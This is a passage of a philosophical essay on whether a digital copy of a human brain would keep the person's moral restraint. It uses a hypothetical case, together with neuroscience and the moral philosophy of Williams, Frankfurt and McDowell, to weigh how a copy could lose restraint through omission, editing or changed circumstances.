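# Whether a Digital Copy of a Human Mind Would Keep the Person's Moral Restraints

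## What it would mean for a digital copy to keep or lose moral restraint

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software that would think and act as that person would. No laboratory has done it with a human brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) discusses the two questions that anyone considering the procedure would probably ask first, which are whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be them. A third question is whether the copy would hold back, as people often do, from something it wanted to do because it would be wrong.

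Suppose Mara has wished her brother-in-law dead for years. He bullies her sister and has cost the family a house, and when the phone rings late at night, Mara catches herself hoping for news of his death. She has had chances to kill him, such as the week she counted out his heart pills while he was ill, but she would never harm him. Now a laboratory copies her brain into a computer and switches the copy on. The copy remembers the pills and the house, and it still wishes him dead. It also has an internet connection and a login for the pharmacy that fills his prescriptions. Would it harm him?

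The obvious answer is that the copy would do what Mara would do, which is nothing. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on choosing the first person to upload, takes roughly this view as a working assumption, that an emulation detailed enough to be indistinguishable from the original brain will inherit the person's traits. That may well be right, but it could fail if Mara's restraint were a *separable component* of her mind, meaning a part that she could lose, or someone could change, while the rest, including her desires, memory and intelligence, stayed roughly the same. A copy might then have Mara's wish without whatever stops her from acting on it. Whether such a copy would still be Mara is a separate question from how it would act.

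### From a brain to a running program

The procedure starts with a scan. In the current method, described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the images and marks where it meets other neurons, and people correct the software's mistakes. Researchers then build a model in which each neuron has a set of equations for how its state changes when signals arrive. The wiring alone doesn't determine many of the numbers in those equations, so researchers would also want recordings of the brain's activity from before death. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every neuron's state from moment to moment, while a robotic or simulated body supplies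 sights and sounds and carries out movements.

Nobody needs to know how Mara's mind works to do any of this. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the process to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the language can do without understanding the program. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an influential roadmap for the field, explicitly adopt the same idea as a hypothesis. So the laboratory would not have to find Mara's restraint to copy it, but it would also have no easy way to check, by inspecting the model, that the restraint had been copied.

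Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation from a simulation, and for Mara a good deal hangs on the difference. Write x(t) for the state of a brain at a moment, I for its inputs and O(t) for its outward behaviour. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries the brain from one state to the next and g is the rule that turns states into behaviour. A program simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces nearly the same behaviour. It emulates the brain if its own internal rule is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

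Suppose a program has matched everything Mara ever said and did. Her past contains no evening on which she held a login to his pharmacy. A simulation may get that evening wrong, since a good match on old inputs guarantees nothing about new ones. An emulation should get it right, because it runs on the rule that Mara runs on. (The strict definition is too strict for real brains. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two systems part ways. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy may then do things that Mara did not do, but only things that she might have done.)

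From here on, *emulation* means a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and their causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. This excludes the simulations near the scale of a human brain that researchers have run on large computing clusters, which use simplified neurons to test feasibility and don't model any particular person. It also excludes software trained to imitate a person, such as Zanichelli and colleagues' example of a language model trained on a diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up. Mara's diary could be full of the wish and contain nothing about why she never acted on it, because nothing happened on those evenings for her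 to record.

A *digital copy* is any software meant to reproduce a particular person's mind. The term covers emulations, which are the strict case, and more loosely *language-model imitations*. A language-model imitation is a language model that has data about a particular person and instructions to answer or act as that person would.

Even the strict case leaves room for error in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom count an "individual brain emulation" as successful if its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and if it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. A copy of Mara without the restraint could meet both conditions. It would remember her childhood and play the piano as she does, and it would still be more like her than like anybody else. The criterion also requires correct responses, but a laboratory can check only the responses it thinks to test,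 and few would think to test what the copy does when left alone with the pharmacy login.

### Which part of "morality" does the restraining

When we say that Mara's morality stops her, the word "morality" covers at least four things, and a copy could in principle lose one and keep the others. *Violence as Situational Action* (Wikström and Treiber, 2009) distinguishes these things in its criminological theory of why people commit violent acts.

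One source of restraint is knowing that an act is wrong. Mara believes that killing her brother-in-law would be wrong, and she would say so if asked. A second is caring that it is wrong. Wikström and Treiber point out that many people accept that hitting someone is wrong, but only some of them feel shame or guilt at doing it, or even at thinking about it. The others give the rule less weight and are more likely to break it. A third is self-control over impulses, which Wikström and Treiber define as inhibiting or interrupting an action that conflicts with the agent's own morality. They note that this ability varies between people and with stress and drink. The last is fear of punishment, or deterrence, which they define as worry about the consequences of breaking a rule.

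*Moral restraint* here means whatever in a person keeps them from doing something they want to do because it would be wrong, as distinct from fear of being caught. The case assumes that Mara would not kill even if she had a method no coroner could detect. If she would, she never had moral restraint about this, only prudence, and a faithful copy of her would be dangerous for reasons unrelated to copying.

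Caring clearly counts as moral restraint. Self-control counts when it serves what the person cares about morally. But self-control also helps people keep to diets, and a copy could have plenty of it and use it to plan a murder patiently.

It is harder to say whether knowing that an act is wrong counts as moral restraint. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some pull against it, so knowledge would include a little restraint. But a copy's ability to explain correctly why murder is wrong doesn't show that it has kept what stops Mara. Research on psychopathy gives some reason to treat the two separately. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) state their conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found a similar gap between judging and choosing in *High levels of psychopathic traits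 alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. The separation is probably less complete than those titles suggest, since in the experiments in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathy did affect some moral judgments, those about causing other people distress.

The definition says "whatever in a person" because moral restraint need not involve a struggle between a wish and conscience, and Mara may have no such struggle. The Centre for Analytic Criminology, in *Situational Action Theory*, a summary of the theory behind Wikström and Treiber's work, stresses that most of the explanation lies in an earlier step, when a person's morals, applied to the situation at hand, filter which actions that person sees as options at all. Someone who does not see a crime as an option does not decide against it and does not need self-control to avoid it. If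 Mara is like that, her copy would have to preserve this filter, and she may have no separate mechanism for holding back a wish to do wrong.

### Three ways the copy could lack it

A copy might lose moral restraint because the laboratory left something out, which we can call *loss by omission*. A wiring diagram of the brain leaves out a lot of chemistry, and Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More*, an article on the prospects of emulation, that the missing chemistry matters to psychology. Serotonin, dopamine and many other substances change how neurons behave without changing how they connect. The diagram also omits hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs, although testosterone, cortisol and serotonin all help to predict aggression. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit this kind of chemical regulation. If Mara's recoil at the thought of hurting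 someone depends on a serotonin system that the model represents crudely, the copy could wake up with her memories and her grievance but no longer be bothered by the thought of the pills.

That story is less likely than it first appears. Serotonin also affects sleep, mood and appetite, so a crude model of it would presumably disturb those too. Hanson expected that most brain models that failed on "hormonal regulation of emotions" would go crazy or attempt suicide. Mandelbaum goes further, arguing that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy that lacked the feelings might have no desires at all, including the wish that someone were dead. Omission is therefore a worry in Mara's case only if the copying would miss what her restraint depends on but still capture what her wish depends on.

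In *loss by editing*, the copying goes well, but someone then alters the copy. Hanson thought it reasonable to suppose that upload brains would have extra wiring to read out their current state and write in a new one, which would let uploads change bodies, travel over communication lines and keep backups. The same wiring would let someone change the state between reading it out and writing it in. For example, the company running Mara's copy might want a tougher negotiator and turn down the copy's response to other people's distress, without thinking about the brother-in-law. A laboratory can copy Mara without knowing where her restraint is, but to remove the restraint neatly it would need to know, or to use trial and error on many copies.

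Under *loss by changed circumstances*, the copy is complete and nobody tampers with it, but it lives in conditions that no longer support the restraint. *Uploading Brain into Computer* assumes that a running emulation will be shaped by its own experiences, which could be strange. Hanson gives an example of uploads that run about 260 times as fast as ordinary people. At that speed, one month in the laboratory would be nearly 22 years for Mara's copy, and it might spend them without its sister, neighbours, or anyone else in front of whom it could feel ashamed. In Wikström and Treiber's theory, whether someone turns to violence always depends partly on the setting, and the Centre for Analytic Criminology adds that people's morals themselves change in response to the settings they take part in. The biological Mara might also lose her restraint after 22 years in those conditions.

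These categories sometimes overlap. If Mara's restraint depends partly on a lurch in her stomach, and the copy has no stomach, one could blame any loss of restraint on either the copying or the copy's surroundings. Since the laboratory set out to reproduce what Mara's brain had to work with, it seems better to call the missing stomach an omission.

Still, these are different claims, and evidence for one may not support another. The claim about omission concerns copies that are not full emulations, so pointing out that a perfect copy would behave like Mara doesn't answer it. It depends on which details brain models leave out and whether restraint is unusually sensitive to them. The claim about editing could be true even if the copy were perfect. It needs evidence that an intervention in a working brain can change restraint and leave the rest alone, which might come from injuries, drugs and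 brain stimulation. The claim about changed circumstances doesn't require restraint to be a separable component, only that it depend in part on how a person lives. The relevant evidence comes from ordinary people whose conditions have changed.

### How researchers test whether two abilities are separate

The standard evidence that parts of the mind are separable is a *dissociation*, a finding that one ability is damaged while another is spared. Andy's Brain Book's *Appendix H* describes the stock example, the patient H.M. Surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampus and surrounding tissue to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards he could still recall events from long before the operation, but he could not form new lasting memories. This suggests that forming memories and keeping them depend on different parts of the brain.

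A dissociation in one direction does not establish that two abilities rely on separate mechanisms, because the lost ability may just be the more demanding one. Damage to a shared mechanism would then affect it first, much as a tired person loses track of a chess game before losing the ability to chat. A dissociation in the opposite direction rules out that explanation. Damage to Broca's area, towards the front of the brain, typically leaves people struggling to produce speech while they still understand a good deal of it, and damage to Wernicke's area, further back, typically leaves speech fluent and comprehension poor. Speaking cannot be both harder and easier than understanding, so a single mechanism that fails on the harder task first cannot explain both kinds of patient.

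For moral restraint, such a pair would be people who lost the restraint but kept their desires, memory and intelligence, and people who lost much of their desire or drive but still cared about right and wrong. Finding both groups would be good evidence that Mara's wish and her restraint depend on different parts.

Opposite dissociations would not prove that the mind is made of fully separate parts, with conscience in one of them. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, describes a simple case in which two tasks share nearly all their machinery and opposite dissociations can still occur. If each task has even one small stage to itself, damage to that stage will spare the other task. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* tests the inference from opposite dissociations to separate parts, using small networks that researchers trained on two tasks and then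 deliberately damaged.

Mara's copy would be dangerous if it lost her restraint but kept the wish, which could happen even if the two are not fully separate in the brain. One convincing case of a person losing restraint while keeping their wishes is enough to show that a mind can end up in that state. If such cases occur only because restraint is the most delicate thing a brain does, a slightly poor copy would lose restraint before anything else. That would make omission more worrying, but it would ease the concern about editing, because fragility alone doesn't mean there is a separate part for an editor to adjust.

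### If nobody can emulate a human brain

All this supposes that emulating a human brain is possible, and it may not be. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is enough to explain what a human brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is a level of detail, somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, below which finer events don't matter, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Chalmers grants that a computer could not reproduce a brain's workings if what neurons do with their inputs were not computable. Mandelbaum raises the more practical doubt that, if the relevant level is as deep as single molecules, the job may be too large for any computer built in the foreseeable future.

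In that case, no emulation of Mara will ever run, and the question applies only to looser copies, namely brain models with known gaps and language models trained on her letters and messages. Nobody claims that these copies work like Mara, so we can't take reassurance from the argument that a copy that works like her must behave like her.

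## The argument that moral restraint can be removed from a mind

Philosophers, neuroscientists and writers on AI have each defended parts of an argument that Mara's copy could keep her wish and lose whatever stops her from acting on it. None of them seems to have put the parts together, but the whole is short:

1. Mara's wish that her brother-in-law were dead and her restraint are distinct states of mind.
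2. These states depend on at least partly distinct mechanisms in her brain.
3. Copying or editing a brain can affect one of these mechanisms and spare the other.
4. So a copy of Mara could have the wish without the restraint.

The argument's conclusion is only that a copy without the person's moral restraints is possible, not that it is likely. The argument also does not cover the loss of restraints through changed circumstances, which could happen even to a mind with no separable parts.

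Two states can differ without depending on different mechanisms, although it is easy to assume otherwise. A radio can play a hymn and then a football match, but it has no hymn-playing part that someone could break.

### Whether the wish and the restraint are distinct states

The argument usually starts from David Hume's claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Mara can use reason to work out how many heart pills would kill a man and to predict that nearly everyone would condemn her for using them. On Hume's view, neither conclusion would move her to act unless she also wanted, feared or cared about something. He called such states passions.

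This separates knowing from caring, but the argument has to separate Mara's wish from her restraint, and both would be passions. Hume's claim that only a contrary impulse can hold a passion back is more helpful. If he is right, Mara's restraint is a second passion opposing her wish, so she has two states.

Freud had a similar view. *Personality and Nature/Nurture*, a psychology textbook chapter, describes his "tug of war" between a person's unconscious drives and a mostly unconscious conscience. Anyone who has written a furious email and then deleted it has probably felt this conflict, whether or not they accept Freud's theory.

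It is less clear whether Mara feels such an urge. People can hope for a death without any urge to cause it, and then they may have nothing to hold back. So the first premise is plausible for many people at some moments, but it's not obviously true of every decent person who wishes someone dead.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a detailed theory of where moral motives come from. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) and earlier work, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, more than 90% of the human brain, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It produces nothing useful at first, but with experience it builds a model of the world and learns to plan. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, and its signals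 train the learning subsystem.

One of those signals is reward. *Social drives 1*, an essay by Byrnes, describes the brain as having a reward function like those that programmers write for AI systems. In this function, pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on for dozens of other things. The same learning program can master chess or Go, depending on what the programmer rewards. Byrnes thinks human and squirrel brains differ in roughly this way. Both have a cortex that can learn many things, but a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards gaining status. He thinks the human steering subsystem also has social instincts that underlie compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice.

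Mara had to learn what brothers-in-law and prescriptions are, and her hypothalamus contains neither concept, so it is unclear how it could make the thought of poisoning her brother-in-law unpleasant.

Byrnes's answer involves circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that each one learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem, such as crying or getting goosebumps, from whatever the person is thinking. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of a punch in the stomach. A circuit that has learned to predict a cringe when someone punches you will also respond, more weakly, when you see someone punch a stranger, because the two thoughts overlap. This gives the steering subsystem a faint signal of what the stranger feels, and that signal can trigger a reward or a penalty.

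Suppose Mara, while counting out the pills, imagined adding another handful. Picturing him clutching his chest would trigger a faint alarm of her own, her steering subsystem would respond with a penalty, and the idea would feel horrible before she had reasoned about it.

Byrnes's account gives some reason to think that intelligence and moral motivation have different sources. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can explain what justice requires and carry out elaborate plans but feel no motivation to be just. But the argument needs the restraint and the wish to depend on different mechanisms, and the division between the two subsystems doesn't separate them. Byrnes holds that all motivation comes ultimately from the steering subsystem, which would include spite. A laboratory that copied Mara's cortex without her hypothalamus would therefore probably get a copy that sooner or later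 wanted very little, rather than a ruthless one.

The separation would have to lie between different circuits within the steering subsystem, and Byrnes suspects that it does. He would be surprised if the circuits behind compassion overlapped much with those behind jealousy, although he admits that it may be too early to speculate.

There is some anatomical evidence that the steering subsystem contains many specialised circuits. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) review recent atlases of the mouse brain and report that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. The cortex has far more neurons but mostly repeats the same types. One would expect this pattern if evolution had built the deep regions from many special-purpose circuits. Chen and Macosko count compassion among the drives that those regions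 encode.

Their review is not independent confirmation of Byrnes, whom they credit with inspiring the idea, and it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A count of cell types in mice can't show that any particular cells keep a person from committing murder. Even a sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

Some of Byrnes's other proposals count against a clean separation. *Social drives 2* describes an innate setting that runs from friend to enemy. When Beth makes her sister Alice's life worse, Alice's brain moves Beth towards the enemy end, and Alice's sympathy for her starts to give way to pleasure in her suffering. If that's right, Mara's pity for her brother-in-law and her ill will towards him may come from shared mechanisms. A fault that disabled those mechanisms could weaken both, but a fault that only pushed the setting towards "enemy"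 would strengthen the wish and weaken the restraint. So a copy could have the wish without the restraint even if the two don't depend on separate mechanisms, and refuting the second premise would not be enough to show that the copy is safe.

According to BrainFacts, Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works on neuroscience, hypothesises that social attachment underlies the moral norms people learn after birth. Attachment depends on the brain chemicals oxytocin and vasopressin, which would give Mara's restraint a chemical basis that a crude brain model might miss. But Mara wishes her brother-in-law dead largely because he bullies her sister, whom she loves. A copy that had lost the capacity for attachment might not care about the bullying.

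### Whether adults still need the drives

Even if Mara learned to care about other people through innate drives, she may no longer need those drives to do so, just as someone who learned to swim with armbands can swim without them.

Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent and self-sustaining. Perhaps Mara was first kind to other children because her mother's approval felt good, and is now kind whether or not anyone approves. If her restraint is self-sustaining in the same way, it could survive a badly modelled hypothalamus, as long as the laboratory copied what she had learned.

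In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes contrasts a "learn-then-get-stuck" theory, in which children acquire patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life, with one in which people keep adjusting to whatever their innate drives reward. He allows that some things do get stuck, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. But he thinks adult motives mostly fit the second theory, because the effects of parenting style tend to fade once children grow up, and because whole populations of adults change their minds, as Americans did about gay marriage.

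This evidence is weaker than it looks for a case like Mara's. The Americans who changed their minds had their innate drives throughout, so their example shows that adult values can change, but not that those values would decay without the drives. Mara's refusal to kill might also tend to persist, as an accent does, rather than change as easily as an opinion about marriage.

A drive could do two separate jobs, training a circuit and rewarding behaviour. Both appear in Byrnes's sketch of how goslings imprint on their mothers, which he offers as plausible rather than established. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, an innate detector for roughly mother-like objects trains a circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at, which could be a boot. The training then stops permanently, and the steering subsystem rewards the gosling for staying close to whatever the circuit recognises.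 Destroying the detector a week later would therefore not stop the gosling from following its mother, but if the reward were destroyed, it would presumably stop following her even though it still recognised her.

An adult copy of Mara could do without her social drives if they were needed only to train her. But if they still supply the penalty that makes the thought of poisoning someone feel horrible, the copy needs them too. Comparing people who suffered brain damage early in life with people who suffered it as adults can help show which possibility is closer to the truth.

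If the drives are still needed, a copy without them might not become dangerous immediately. It could wake up with all of Mara's habits and lose them gradually, as it kept thinking of harming her brother-in-law without feeling bad about it. A test on the first morning might show nothing wrong. At the speed of Hanson's fast uploads, a four-hour afternoon in the laboratory would give the copy about six weeks to change.

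### What copying or editing would have to do

Even if restraint has its own mechanism, the copying would have to damage that mechanism and spare the one behind the wish. Hanson gave an early description of loss by omission when he remarked on brain models that go crazy because they get the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. He describes a general breakdown, though, and doesn't say that these models would lose their morals. A copy of Mara in that state wouldn't be able to log in to a pharmacy system.

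The copies to worry about are those that still function. Hanson expects investors to fund uploads because uploads can work, at first in jobs such as writing novels or doing mathematics. A laboratory with that aim would discard the copies that broke down and keep those that could do the job, including any that had lost only their moral restraint. This selection could make the fault more common among the copies a laboratory keeps than among those it builds.

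The case for editing is stronger, because an editor can keep trying. Hanson imagines people changing the values of uploads with the equivalent of psychoactive drugs, or even torture, and rerunning the experiment from an identical starting point. He doesn't advocate this, but he expects someone would do it if it worked. The rerunning matters most, because a doctor who gives Mara a drug changes the only Mara there is. With a saved copy, an editor could try ten thousand adjustments on the same Mara and keep the version that drove the hardest bargains and still remembered the clients' names.

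Hanson also suspects that such editing would be unnecessary, because people's values already vary enough that investors could pick people whose values suited them. That would be a reason to expect less editing, but not to think it would fail.

A reader commenting on Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of uploads, suggests that researchers with full power to read and rewrite an emulated brain could align it with human interests far better than they could an artificial neural network, which they would understand less well. The reader concedes that this would be pretty dystopian. If it worked, the same tools could presumably also make an emulation behave worse.

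### The reply that a perfect copy leaves nothing out

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who hopes to upload his own brain, reportedly gave the natural reply to such worries in an interview that Althouse (2014) quotes on her blog. If you copy the entire brain, including the parts involved in emotion, he asked, "why wouldn't you have humor, why wouldn't you have empathy?"

A true emulation of Mara also has whatever in her brain restrains her from killing, whether or not anyone has found it. For any complete copy, this seems to me to fully answer the worry that restraint would be left out.

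Althouse pointed out that Koene's claim depends on the copy omitting nothing. She is right, and people who worry about omission doubt that a real laboratory would meet that condition. She also asked why a brain cut off from its body and the rest of its nervous system wouldn't produce rage and sadness instead of friendlier emotions, but she gave no evidence that it would.

The reply doesn't address editing or changed circumstances, which affect the copy after it is made. A perfect copy might even be easier to edit successfully, since it has no faults that could make an adjustment go wrong.

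Dearnaley adds that even a faithful copy inherits only an ordinary human conscience, which is far from perfect goodwill. He grants that most people have a working conscience and some instinct for fairness. But he notes that having human desires is different from caring about what other humans desire, and that people would not have invented locks if everyone reliably cared about others' desires. He also thinks that uploads would be harder to control than ordinary people, since they could run faster, make backups and duplicate themselves.

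Dearnaley's main evidence that power would make this worse is that very few dictators have served their citizens well. He admits that dictators may be a biased sample, and I think this is a serious problem for the inference, because ruthless people are more likely to become dictators. We can therefore learn little from the record about what power would do to Mara. Still, he is right that a faithful copy need not be safe. Mara, by assumption, would not kill even if nobody could catch her. Many people have never had to find out whether that is true of them, and a faithful copy of someone held back only by fear might discover that it had much less to fear.

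### Three models of what restraint is

A damaged copy's behavior would depend on how moral restraint works. Psychologists and philosophers have offered at least three models, and invented numbers make it easier to see how they differ.

On the *brake model*, restraint is a separate force that holds back a desire already formed. This is roughly how Hume and Freud saw it. Mara acts only if her wish is stronger than her restraint and her fear of being caught combined. If her wish is 5, her restraint 8 and her fear 3, she does nothing, because 5 is less than 11. A copy with the same wish and fear but a restraint of 0 acts, because 5 is more than 3. If the copy's fear is 6 instead, it doesn't act, even with no restraint.

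On the brake model, a copy could lose all its moral restraint and still behave well until it found a way to avoid being caught. Smaller losses could also stay hidden. With fear at 3, restraint could fall from 8 to 2 without changing what the copy did, but a slight further drop would then make it misbehave. A copy that had lost only self-control, and still cared about right and wrong, might be horrified by what it had done.

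On the *valuation model*, restraint is the weight a person gives to harm to others when deciding what to do. Say that Mara would gain 5 from her brother-in-law's death, that the harm to him is 10, and that her weight for harm is 0.8. Leaving fear aside, killing him is worth

5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3,

so she has no reason to do it and may feel no struggle. If the weight falls to 0.3, killing him is worth 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2, and the copy has a reason to go ahead. Byrnes's theory fits this model better than the brake model, because he thinks that what matters is whether the thought of doing something is appealing or aversive when it comes to mind.

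If the weight applies to everything the copy does, a drop in it should show up in small matters first. For example, a lie might benefit the copy by 3 and harm a colleague by 4. At a weight of 0.8, the lie is worth −0.2, and the copy tells the truth. At 0.7, the lie is worth 0.2, and the copy tells it, but killing the brother-in-law is still worth −2. A laboratory that took petty selfishness seriously might therefore get some warning.

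The loss might also weaken the motive. Suppose 3 of the 5 points Mara would gain come from relief on her sister's behalf. If the copy's concern for the sister shrinks in the same proportion as its concern for everyone else, the gain falls to about 3.1, and the net value of killing him is barely above zero. A copy that has stopped caring about people in general may have little desire to avenge one of them. The danger is greater if the copy stops caring only about him.

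On the *exclusion model*, a decent person doesn't consider killing as an option. Mara considers finding her sister a lawyer, lending her a spare room and shouting at him down the phone, but not using the pills. She knows that an overdose would kill him, just as a driver knows that turning the wheel would take the car off a bridge, but she doesn't consider giving him one. Philosophers who write about moral incapacity, a person's inability to bring themselves to do certain things, defend a view like this.

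If the copy refrains from killing because it never considers killing an option, there is no level of restraint to lower. Reducing its self-control would make it shout at someone more, but would not make it kill him. If this restraint did fail, it would probably fail abruptly, because the copy either considers an option or doesn't. Once it considered killing, it would need an inhibition against killing, or a consideration that outweighed the reasons for it, to reject the option. It might have neither, because it had never needed them. It is hard to say what could make the copy start considering killing. Perhaps it would take a broad change in how the copy sees other people, or perhaps somebody's suggestion would be enough.

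The argument fits the brake model best, since that model treats the wish and the restraint as separate forces. It also works on the valuation model if "restraint" means a weight rather than a force. On the exclusion model the first premise is doubtful, because Mara has the wish but no second state opposing it. Something in her brain must still account for what she leaves off the list, but it may be spread across most of what she has learned about people. If so, neither a copying fault nor an editor could easily remove it without changing the rest of her.

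In Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic" (1990), a man wants to kill the person who killed his wife but is convinced that killing is wrong, so he buys a brain implant to overcome the conviction. The story is fiction and not evidence that such an implant could exist, but it shows how the models differ. On the brake model, the implant releases a wish that was there all along. On the valuation model, an implant that made human life matter less to him would make his wife's life matter less too, and might take away his reason for revenge. On the exclusion model, it is hard to see why he would buy the implant, since a man who didn't regard killing as an option would have no use for it. His conviction kept him from killing, but it didn't keep him from getting rid of the conviction itself. If Mara's copy could edit itself, her restraint would also have to keep the copy from removing it.

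## Objections from the philosophy of character and moral motivation

Many philosophers would say this argument is wrong about people like Mara. They think a decent person who says "I could never do that" is describing her whole character, not the condition of one part of her mind. Others hold that she couldn't lose her motive not to kill while she still believed murder was wrong, or doubt that morality is a single thing a copy could lose. If they are right, a copy with Mara's wish but not her restraint may be impossible, or at least much harder to produce by accident than it seems.

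### Moral incapacity

Mara has the pills, knows the dose and could easily count out too many. Her friends would still say she couldn't poison anyone, and they would mean it as praise. In *Moral incapacity* (1993, online edition 2010), the British philosopher Bernard Williams took this use of "couldn't" to describe a real incapacity, one that expresses the person's moral life.

Roman Altshuler explains the idea in a chapter of *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (Perry and Herrera, 2013) by contrasting moral incapacity with psychological incapacity, such as being unable to eat the brains of living monkeys. People with a psychological incapacity would fail if they tried, and they plan around it as they would around being unable to get to work in five minutes. People with a moral incapacity don't try, and for them "I can't" is the conclusion of deliberation. If Mara lay awake one night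 and honestly considered the pills, her sister's safety and the lost house, she might conclude "I can't", and she would be discovering something about herself rather than choosing it. For Williams, she need not have actually deliberated, as long as her existing dispositions would have led her to that conclusion.

Mara's restraint is the combined effect of her other dispositions, including her loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and ways of judging people, rather than a separate disposition. If a laboratory copied all the rest of Mara, it would therefore copy her restraint too.

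The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called some actions *unthinkable*. According to Piper's summary of his essay "Rationality and the Unthinkable" in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a person may be well placed to do something, have a reason to do it and want to, yet be unable to bring herself to do it because it would violate her deepest commitments. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, adds that being rational requires certain choices to be out of the question. Hume had remarked that reason alone doesn't forbid someone to let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratch on a finger. Frankfurt answers that something would be wrong with people who had to weigh up those two options, even if they decided to spare the world.

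The reply is that changing one part of a deliberation can change its conclusion. Suppose Mara concludes "I can't" partly because she winces when she pictures her brother-in-law in pain. A copy that no longer winced could weigh the same considerations in the same order and conclude "I could". Her restraint can express her whole character and still depend on one reaction that can fail by itself, just as a violinist's playing expresses years of training but stops if she damages a nerve in her hand.

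Williams accepted that a person might break these limits under torture, and that an incapacity may not outlast a change of character. Frankfurt is stricter, and holds that a rational person could not make certain choices under any circumstances. But he also says that these limits depend on contingent facts about us rather than on logic, so a copy might lack them if those facts were different for it. Altshuler reports that the philosopher Gary Watson compares such incapacities to those of agoraphobics who can leave the house only when it catches fire. Watson holds that their incapacity is real even though an emergency can overcome it. Mara's incapacity might likewise be real but depend on ordinary conditions, which a copy might not have.

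It is also unclear what it means for restraint to depend on the whole character. Suppose four things support Mara's "I can't": some pity for him, horror at the thought of being a killer, unwillingness to lie to her sister for life, and the conviction that nobody has the right. Suppose also that copying has a 10% chance of destroying each of them, independently of the others. If "I can't" needs all four, the chance that copying destroys it is

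1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

If any one of them would be enough, the chance is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001.

The same character could make restraint either fragile or very robust, and Williams's account doesn't determine which. The second number is probably too optimistic, because a single fault in how the model handles emotion could weaken several supports at once.

Craig Taylor's example of a revolutionary raises another difficulty. The man deliberates, decides to kill someone who has betrayed his group, takes aim and finds that he can't pull the trigger, even though all his deliberation favoured shooting. Williams answers that the man could have gone through a different deliberation, which would have expressed the dispositions that stopped him. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) defends this sort of answer to apparent cases of incapacity without deliberation. This answer may well save Williams's definition.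 But the revolutionary's actual reasoning didn't stop him, so a copy that reasoned in exactly the same way but lacked whatever did stop him would fire.

People can also be wrong about their own limits. Frankfurt hoped to show that even utilitarians, who in theory will do anything that produces the most happiness, may find some acts unthinkable. Piper replies that such cases show only that people can falsely believe they are prepared to do anything. Presumably people who sincerely say "I could never" can be wrong too. The philosopher Ton van den Beld noticed that Martin Luther, after saying "Here I stand, I can do no other", added "God help me". He concluded that such necessities are really principles people actively endorse, and that people need help to live up to them. If he's right, a copy that remembered making a commitment might still fail to keep it.

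The objection still shows that a copy is less likely to lose only its moral restraint than the argument suggests. If Mara's restraint draws on much of her character, a fault large enough to remove it would probably change other things. A copy that could poison her brother-in-law might also be able to read her sister's letters, or to walk past a child who had fallen in the road. The laboratory could notice such changes, but they don't make the copy impossible.

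### Silencing

On Williams's account, Mara could consider killing her brother-in-law before finding that she can't. On the view of John McDowell, a philosopher who draws heavily on Aristotle, she may have nothing to consider.

Aristotle distinguished virtue from self-control, or continence. Suppose a cashier hands two customers too much change and both give it back. The virtuous customer returns it gladly, while the self-controlled one wishes she could keep it. Schroeder (2016), in *The Harmony Thesis and the Problem of Continence in Contemporary Virtue Ethics*, describes the idea behind this distinction, that virtuous people feel no inner conflict because their reasons, desires and actions agree. McDowell's explanation is that virtue *silences* reasons for acting wrongly. On his view, as Eylon (2009) describes it in *Virtue and Continence*, a virtuous person can't recognise a reason to act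 non-virtuously as a reason, and is never inclined to act that way. For the virtuous customer, the fact that she could use the money is not even a weak reason to keep it.

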